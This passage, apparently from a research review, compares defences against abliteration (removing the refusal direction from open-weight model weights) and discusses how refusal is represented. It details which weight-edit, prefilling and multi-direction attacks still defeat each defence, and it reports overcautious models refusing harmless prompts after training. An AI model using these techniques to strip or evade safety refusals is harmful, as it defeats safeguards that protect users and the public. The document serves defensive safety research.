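INSEP leads by a wide margin on most models, but on Mistral 7B it only narrowly beats ART, 0.629 to 0.614. Mistral is also the one model where another defence, circuit breakers, has a better worst-case composite. The worst-case column matters more to a developer who is about to publish weights. LAT's score falls by more than half in that column, because LAT stops prefilling almost completely but leaves the model vulnerable to the search.

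### What each part of INSEP contributes

Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B with one part missing at a time:

| Version | Composite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.878 |
| Random prompts and layers | 0.856 |
| No L_refuse | 0.798 |
| No L_prefill | 0.774 |
| No separability loss | 0.705 |
| No separability loss, random prompts and layers | 0.692 |
| No L_comply | 0.486 |

The elaborate selection of prompts seems to add little. Choosing prompts and layers at random made the result worse by 0.022, which could be due to chance given standard errors of 0.010 and 0.013.

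Without any of its separability components, INSEP still scored 0.692, compared with 0.607 for ART and 0.471 for the undefended model. More than half of INSEP's gain on this model therefore comes from ordinary training on the model's own refusals and answers, and from training it to refuse after a compliant opening. The separability loss matters most against the weight edits. Without the loss and the selection, harm was 0.430 under projection (0.052 with the complete method), 0.448 when the attack removed several directions (0.076) and 0.381 under the search (0.076). The affine attack was weak with or without them.

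They also checked directly whether the groups overlap, using new prompts and Llama 3.2 1B. Before training, a harmful prompt lay further along the refusal direction than a harmless one with probability 0.997. Afterwards the probability was 0.488, no better than guessing. A different direction, which accounts for the spread of the activations, still separated the groups with probability 0.999, so the overlap is confined to the direction that attackers usually estimate. But removing this other direction did not work as an attack on the INSEP model, producing harm of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 for the undefended model.

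### The independent test of ART

The benchmark partly confirms Kuo and colleagues' finding that ART helps against abliteration. ART did better than no defence on six of the eight models.

The comparison may understate ART's effectiveness. Its published learning rate is too low for a LoRA, but Brugere and colleagues raised it only for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B. On those two models, ART cut harm under projection from 0.452 to 0.027 and from 0.801 to 0.160, respectively. On the other six they kept the published rate, and harm under projection rose on five of them, for example from 0.647 to 0.831 on Qwen3 14B. They also trained every model for only 200 steps, whereas Kuo and colleagues used 1,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. This pattern suggests that undertraining contributed to the weak results, but no experiment has tested whether more training would fix them.

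### Why ReFAT looks strong in one test and weak in another

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53.3 to 10.4 percent. In the benchmark, it raised average harm under projection from 0.455 to 0.643. Brugere and colleagues ran experiments that bear on three possible explanations:

- ReFAT never trains on prefilled answers. Adding a prefill term lowered its harm under prefilling on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.532 to 0.199, still above the undefended model's 0.101. If nothing else changed, its composite would rise only from 0.291 to about 0.36.
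- The score includes prefilling, which ReFAT was not built to stop. Without prefilling, ReFAT's mean composite is 0.371 and the undefended models' is 0.432, and ReFAT is still behind on the same five models.
- The default settings may not suit these models. A search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5 7B raised ReFAT's composite to 0.398 at best, while the undefended model scored 0.503 in the same test.

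These three causes therefore explain only part of the gap, at least on Qwen2.5 7B. The remaining explanations are conjectures, because no experiment has tested each one separately.

Yu and colleagues may have used a weak attack. Xie and colleagues' ablation attack succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests to the undefended Llama 3 8B. Both groups attacked the same public model, so the difference between their results must come from the attack, the requests or the judge. LAT's figures also differ, at 45.0 and 91.0 percent, but Xie and colleagues do not say which version of LAT they used, so part of that gap could come from training. ReFAT's 10.4 percent might well have been higher under the stronger attack.

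A weak attack can't be the main explanation, though, because the same attack succeeded on more than 85 percent of requests to Mistral and Gemma before training, and ReFAT still cut those rates to about 20 percent. LAT's results are also less contradictory than they look, since LAT did little better than no defence in both papers.

In the other independent test of ReFAT, by Muhamed and colleagues, it protected Llama 3 8B well against plain ablation but hardly at all against an automated search over weight edits. Brugere and colleagues got a similar result from their search on Qwen2.5 7B, where harm was 0.847 with or without ReFAT. The two groups disagree only about simpler edits.

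The training data could explain that disagreement. Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT on BeaverTails and Alpaca instead of the original data, and their search over settings did not vary the data. Two of their results suggest that the fine-tuning itself weakened the models. Harm under prefilling rose fivefold on Qwen2.5 7B, even though prefilling doesn't alter the refusal direction. The ReFAT models also all had similar composite scores, between 0.29 and 0.51, whatever model they started from. ReFAT beat the undefended version only on Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B, the three models with the lowest scores before training.

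Training the same models on the same data without removing the direction would test this explanation, because it would show how much of the damage comes from the data. Yu and colleagues included such a control in their evaluation, but the benchmark lacks one.

The benchmark also differs in its models and attacks. None of its eight models appeared in the ReFAT paper, although one is a newer version of Mistral 7B. Its attacks edit the weights, so they affect every token, including the answer's. The attack by Yu and colleagues may have changed only the last token of the user's turn. If so, the ReFAT model could have used later tokens to recover, which would fit the refusals they saw after a friendly opening. The benchmark's attacker also picks the layer that works best against each defended model. Either difference in the attacks would make the new test harder, but neither explains why ReFAT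 did worse than no defence.

That last finding depends on how the score combines the attacks. In the worst-case composite, ReFAT does better than no defence on seven of the eight models, because the search elicits somewhat less harm from ReFAT models on average (0.704 compared with 0.820). ReFAT does worse than no defence in the main ranking because it made models more vulnerable to attacks that had worked less well before. On Phi-4, the most extreme case, harm under projection rose from 0.097 to 0.819.

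The benchmark is therefore good evidence that ReFAT is hard to reproduce from its paper, a problem Coalson and Hong also reported. It is weaker evidence against the idea of training with the refusal feature removed, and it provides little evidence about DeepRefusal, which chooses its direction differently and trains on different data.

### Limits of the evidence for INSEP

INSEP's developers chose the attacks, wrote the scoring formula and reimplemented three of the rival methods. Three of the four attacks that edit weights start from the difference in means, which is the quantity INSEP trains the model to hide. The attack that removes several directions is a fairer test because it finds those directions by a different method. It harmed INSEP more than any other attack did on four of the eight models, but its average harm was only 0.113.

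The attacker's prompts also came mostly from the same datasets as INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues tested whether this mattered on Llama 3.2 1B by estimating the direction from an unrelated dataset. The two groups then overlapped less, with a separation probability of 0.65, but harm stayed at 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. INSEP's protection evidently doesn't depend on the attacker using familiar prompts, at least for this small model.

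INSEP was more vulnerable to changes in token position. It hides the signal only at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could also estimate the direction at the four tokens before it, the worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

The most important missing test is an attack that optimises a direction against the finished INSEP model. The attacks in the benchmark estimate their directions from the defended model, but they use averages or similar summaries of its activations. An attacker could instead use gradients to search for the direction that best switches refusal off, whether or not it separates the two groups. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this. Muhamed and colleagues also did not include INSEP in the tests where an attacker who kept estimating new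 directions eventually overcame every defence tested.

INSEP gives no real protection against harmful fine-tuning. After such fine-tuning, harm on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defence. INSEP can also increase over-refusal. Phi-4 refused 10.3 percent of harmless test requests before INSEP and 21.7 percent after.

### Hiding the direction or falsifying the answers

Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that the newer ones do not uniformly resist refusal removal. Developers therefore can't count on newer models to solve the problem.

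Some defences mislead the attacker instead of making the two groups overlap. Refusal aliases replace the activations that carry refusal with small random vectors and adjust later layers to read them. This made Gemma 2 9B more resistant to abliteration but cut its GSM8K score from 56.2 to 33.6 percent. Decoy directions give the attacker a false signal to remove. They need careful optimisation, because random decoys lowered ablation's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1 to 72.3 percent.

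Truong points out that hiding the direction is useless if the original weights are public, because an attacker can edit those instead. The same is true of INSEP, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART. Researchers tested these defences on models that anyone can already download, but they would help only if a developer applied them before a model's first release.

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. The training simulates abliteration, as ART does, but teaches the edited model to give fluent answers with a critical error. In seven of the eight models tested, the method met its preset targets, and judges found fatal errors in 51 to 90 percent of the attacked models' answers to hazardous requests. An attacker who samples many answers can still get some correct ones.

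A small experiment in the same paper supports the idea of simulating an attack during training. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78 percent of replies from the intact model but in 0.1 percent after abliteration. After training under simulated abliteration, with a penalty for changing the intact model's behaviour, it appeared in 0.6 percent of replies from the intact model and in almost 100 percent after real abliteration. Training in one state may not carry over to the other, which is a good reason for ReFAT to train with the refusal feature both present and removed.

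## What the training shows about how refusal is represented

An attack success rate shows whether a model still refuses, but not how it represents refusal. Training against ablation could spread the refusal signal over many directions, move it to another direction or layer, or sharpen it along its original direction. This matters because an attacker can find and remove a signal that has moved, but a signal spread over many directions would survive the loss of any one.

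Researchers have looked for such changes in models trained with LAT, with R2D2, or on different kinds of refusals. None of these studies measured a ReFAT or DeepRefusal model, so the evidence for those two methods comes mainly from how the trained models respond to ablation.

### A sharper signal after latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the chat model Llama 2 7B. One had only its ordinary safety training. The other two had extra training, one against changes to the token embeddings and the other, using LAT, against changes to the residual stream at the fourth layer. This LAT is simpler than the one in ReFAT's evaluation because its changes are chosen only to raise the model's loss, not to produce a particular harmful answer.

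They computed a difference in means from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the last token in layer 14 of 32. They then projected it out at every layer and token. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each version still refused, so higher is better.

| Version | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
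|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The LAT model refused less than the other models when each had its own refusal direction removed. It refused 21 points less than the embedding-trained model, which is too large a gap to be due to chance, and 3.5 points less than the original model, which could be due to chance.

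To explain the result, Abbas and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the differences between paired harmful and harmless activations. This method finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the differences' squared length, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the largest share of the remainder, and so on. The first two shares were 49.4 and 4.8 percent in the original model, 43.8 and 4.8 percent after embedding-space training, and about 54 and 20 percent after LAT. The differences are therefore more concentrated in the LAT model, where two directions account for about 74 percent of the squared length, compared with about half in the other two models.

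A refusal signal is easier to remove when it lies mostly along one direction, because a single vector then captures more of it. Suppose two harmful requests differ from their harmless counterparts by (4, 1) and (4, −1). The average difference is (4, 0), and projecting out the first axis deletes 94 percent of each difference's squared length. If the differences are (4, 3) and (4, −3), the average is still (4, 0), but the projection deletes only 64 percent. Each request keeps a component of size 3, which could still trigger a refusal.

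The first column of the table is a poor guide to robustness, though, because a different vector is ablated from each model. When either of the two shared vectors is ablated from all three versions, the LAT model refuses most often. The LAT model's vector also reduces refusal the most in the other two versions. The embedding-trained model seemed robust largely because its own activations gave a poor estimate of the direction, and its refusal rate fell from 38.1 to 13.7 percent when the LAT model's vector was used instead. LAT apparently made the direction easier to estimate without making the model depend on it more. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with circuit breakers on Llama 3.

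"Sharper" is also only partly accurate. LAT changed the second direction's share most, raising it from about 5 to 20 percent, so the signal is now spread more evenly across two directions, with less of it outside them. This may be why *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, describes the encoding as more distributed, while the paper calls it more concentrated. Neither text reports a move between layers, and ablation worked best at layer 14 in all three versions.

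### A move to the first layer under R2D2

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, did report that the refusal direction moved. They trained the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 steps with R2D2 and, in a separate run, for 500 steps on ordinary UltraChat conversations. At several checkpoints they searched for the direction that best controlled refusal while barely changing the model's output on safe prompts. For the R2D2 run, the table gives the layer of that direction, the percentage of a fixed set of GCG attacks that succeeded, and the percentage of safe XSTest prompts refused.

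| Step | Best layer, R2D2 | GCG success, R2D2 | Safe prompts refused, R2D2 | GCG success, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0.0 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 24 | 0.0 | 100 | 57.0 |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5 | 66.4 | 58.8 |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 57.8 |

The best direction's move to an early layer can't explain R2D2's robustness, because it happened as the attacks began to succeed again. When Lan and colleagues generated new GCG attacks against the model from step 500, 61.3 percent succeeded. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the same move by step 50 and gave little protection. The early R2D2 model was robust because it didn't answer harmless requests either. It refused every safe prompt on XSTest and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests.

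It is also doubtful that refusal itself moved to layer 0. After step 100, directions in late layers could still separate harmful from safe prompts, but they exceeded the limit on side effects. The selection therefore defaulted to a direction in layer 0, which scored about 0.20 for controlling refusal, compared with 0.97 for the directions selected earlier. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions from that layer at step 500, GCG's success rate fell to zero and refusals of safe prompts rose to 96.8 percent. Removing a refusal direction should have the opposite effect. A plausible explanation is that the edit damaged the model's ability to read the prompt, since the share of clearly helpful answers to ordinary requests also fell, from 25 to 3.3 percent.

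The effective rank stayed near 1.24 throughout training, where 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line. Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 did not add independent refusal directions. But they compared average differences, taken at various layers and token positions, so their measure could miss signals that cancel out in an average. A ReFAT model may depend on such signals.

### How the wording of refusals shapes the direction

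Some of the concentration may come from the refusals in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, by Labunets, traces it to their first word. When training raises the probability of a first token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = −w_r + Wp

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, W holds these vectors for the whole vocabulary, and p is the model's current probability for each token. A training step moves the activation against g, and so towards w_r. Training examples therefore push the activation in much the same direction if every refusal starts with "I", and in different directions if the first words vary.

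Labunets measures the effect with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by their squared length along the strongest direction. A value of 1 means that all the vectors lie along one direction. For the first words of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if all refusals start alike and 8 if eight openings are equally common. The shares that Abbas and colleagues report give about 1.9 for the LAT model, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for the embedding-trained model. The three models rank in the same order by how well they withstood the removal of their own directions.

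To test the idea, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, separately on each set, and compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank and a smaller loss of refusals under ablation. Over all of training, the largest loss was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16.

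Those figures correspond to 22 and 15 of the 40 questions. That gap could be chance, so the trend across the five models is stronger evidence. The attack also removed only one direction, and a signal with a stable rank of 2 or 3 might still disappear if an attacker removed two or three. Labunets leaves that question for later work. In the unmodified model, the same comparison across groups of harmful prompts showed only a slight effect on refusals.

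Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the whole refusal, using GPT-4o to answer 4,289 harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and then a short ethical explanation. They combined these answers with 5,711 harmless examples, fine-tuned three models on the result, and recomputed the refusal direction for each trained model before abliterating that model. The figures are the percentages of 550 harmful questions that the models refused.

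| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions. They base this on the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations in the final layer, which abliteration reduced by 26 percent in the original Llama 2 (from 112.0 to 83.3) and by 18 percent in the retrained one (from 74.6 to 61.0). But the abliterated original refused only a fifth of the questions, even though its averages were still further apart than the retrained model's were before abliteration. Distance evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses, and it doesn't measure how many directions are involved.

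A simpler explanation is that the model refuses later in its answer. A model that opens with a neutral overview doesn't need to start refusing at its first token. The direction estimated before the answer may then mostly encode how to begin, and removing it would leave a later decision to refuse intact. In that case, the training spread refusal over more tokens, but not necessarily over more directions. Estimating directions where the explicit refusal begins would help distinguish between these explanations. The study also lacks a control with short refusals to the same requests, so the additional refusal data could account for part of the gain.

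Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, make a similar inference about pretraining. They tested versions of the small model SmolLM2 1.7B pretrained on data with different safety measures. The version that combined filtering, cautionary rewrites of unsafe text, safety tags and refusals lost the fewest refusals under attack. But their attack, as described, subtracts each group's average before finding the direction of greatest variation. This removes the difference between the groups' averages, so the direction they removed from the model may not have been the refusal direction. Qwen3 lost no refusals in their test, whereas projection made an undefended Qwen3 14B produce a lot of harmful output in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark.

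The training objective, as well as the training text, affects how refusal is represented. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: imitation, preference optimisation, and imitation of answers that reason about safety first. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the difference between the representations of harmful and harmless prompts peaked in a band of layers after the first two kinds of training and rose gradually after the third. The models with the gradual rise were not the most robust. On jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate for Llama was 47.8 percent after imitation, 45.3 percent after imitation with reasoning, and 21.8 percent after preference optimisation.

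### One direction, a cone or a shared core

These studies all measure a direction, but researchers disagree about whether refusal has only one. Arditi and colleagues describe refusal as one-dimensional because adding or removing a single vector changed the behaviour of all 13 models they tested.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, proposes concept cones instead. A cone is the set of all directions that result from adding certain basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

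C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k, with every λ ≥ 0}

If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, and any direction in it controls refusal. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) untouched. The difference in means would then be one direction among many, and not necessarily the one whose removal has the fewest side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues also used gradient-based optimisation to find directions, and compared the side effects of removing these with those of removing the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, and removing the optimised direction lowered it by 1.8. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the losses were 7.5 and 2.5 points. The difference in means evidently includes components unrelated to refusal.

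*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but adding any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body.

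The similarity is less surprising because, at the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for differences. However, Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker strengths. Removing the directions shows the differences between them more clearly. The figures are the percentages of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused.

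| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Geometry explains part of this contrast. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one leaves 87 percent of the other's length, which may be enough to produce a refusal. But adding either one pushes the activation along both.

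The strong effect of the mixed direction partly supports Arditi and colleagues, because the direction is still a single vector. Joad and colleagues attribute the effect to a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal. They found this core using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many narrow features, along with many other features specific to particular topics or styles. A direction from varied prompts would capture the core, while one from a single topic would mix the core with some of the specific features.

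The low figures for general safety in the paper's table need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with its text, which describes refusals on safety topics as collapsing when this direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues also got an edited Qwen 7B to give harmful answers to about three quarters of requests, using one direction from general harmful prompts. They used 128 prompts of each kind, compared with 32 here, so some of the narrow directions may be noisy.

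### Harmfulness as a separate signal

A third possibility is that the model first recognises harm and then decides to refuse, using a separate signal for each step. Chua and colleagues found jailbreaks that suppressed one of these signals and left the other active. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* offers evidence from models that had lost refusal through ablation or had never had it. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, read harmfulness from the residual stream, and training penalised the activations it marked as harmful. When the probe stayed fixed, the models evaded it by shifting their activations across its boundary, and they still produced mostly harmful text. Harmfulness remained linearly encoded, so a model can recognise harm without refusing.

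What a model learns from training with one direction removed depends on whether that direction encodes harmfulness or refusal. The difference in means may encode both, since harmful prompts also lead to refusals. If ReFAT's direction mostly encodes harmfulness, as its token position suggests, ReFAT mostly trains a model to recognise harm from other clues. DeepRefusal chooses its direction among the template tokens, where Chua and colleagues measured refusal, so it would mostly train a model to refuse by another route when its recognition of harm is intact.

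### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in what the model still has when the trainer removes one direction, and so in which attacks should work after training.

| Account | What remains during training | Attack that should still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Almost nothing, so the model has to build a new signal | Removing the new direction |
| Cone | Other directions that control refusal | Removing several directions together |
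| Shared core | Signals specific to a topic or style | Removing a direction estimated from varied prompts |
| Separate harmfulness | Recognition of harm | Disguising the request so that it no longer seems harmful |

Each account has some support. The DeepRefusal version of Llama 2 remained vulnerable to a recomputed direction, as the one-direction account predicts. The Llama 3 version did not, and both that result and Coalson and Hong's ten-round experiment fit a cone better. CodeAttack succeeded on the DeepRefusal version of Mistral, which would be expected if harmfulness is represented separately from refusal and the code hides the harm. But the attack almost never worked on the other three models.

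Joad and colleagues tested only undefended models. No published comparison of this kind has yet tried their mixed direction on a model trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal, which would be a demanding test. ReFAT's failures on unusual language are at least consistent with a direction derived from too narrow a set of prompts. The accounts could also all be true, since a model could recognise harm separately and then refuse through a cone with a shared core.

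### Refusing without one direction

Low attack success after ablation shows that the model can refuse without that direction. It is tempting to conclude that refusal has become distributed, but at least four other explanations would produce the same result:

- The model may have a second direction that does the whole job. An attacker who finds it needs to remove only one more vector.
- The model may repair the damage later. Joad and colleagues cite work on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until something suppresses earlier refusal features. The ReFAT model's refusals after a friendly opening could also be a late repair.
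- The attacker may have removed the wrong vector, as probably happened with the embedding-trained Llama 2.
- Projection may have left the refusal feature too high. If harmful prompts average 2 along r and harmless ones average −4, setting the feature to 0 leaves it closer to the harmful average. Yu and colleagues note that zeroing the direction does not necessarily stop a model from refusing for this reason.

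A defence can also deliberately create the situation that the third explanation describes. Truong's refusal aliases, which hide the refusal direction, raised refusals after abliteration by 14.7 points on Gemma 2 9B and by 2.2 points on Llama 3 8B. On Gemma, harmful output stayed about as common as without the defence, despite the higher refusal rate.

Lan and colleagues propose that a model has redundant refusal if, after one direction is removed, it still refuses harmful requests and stays useful on harmless ones. This test excludes models that refuse everything, but a model with a single backup direction would pass. A stricter test would also remove several directions together, including directions estimated from varied prompts and from related models. It would also compare ablation before the answer with ablation during it, to detect refusal that recovers late. Xie and colleagues did not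 report removing a set of directions together from a DeepRefusal model.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, describes two measurements that would help show how ablation training changes refusal. One tracks how a trained model's activations shift relative to the original refusal cone, and the other estimates a new cone from the trained model and compares it with the original. Researchers could apply both to ReFAT and DeepRefusal models and to controls trained on the same data without ablation. If the new cone had more independent directions than the control's, that would support the idea that ablation training spreads refusal out. A cone of the same size at a large angle to the original would mean that refusal had moved.
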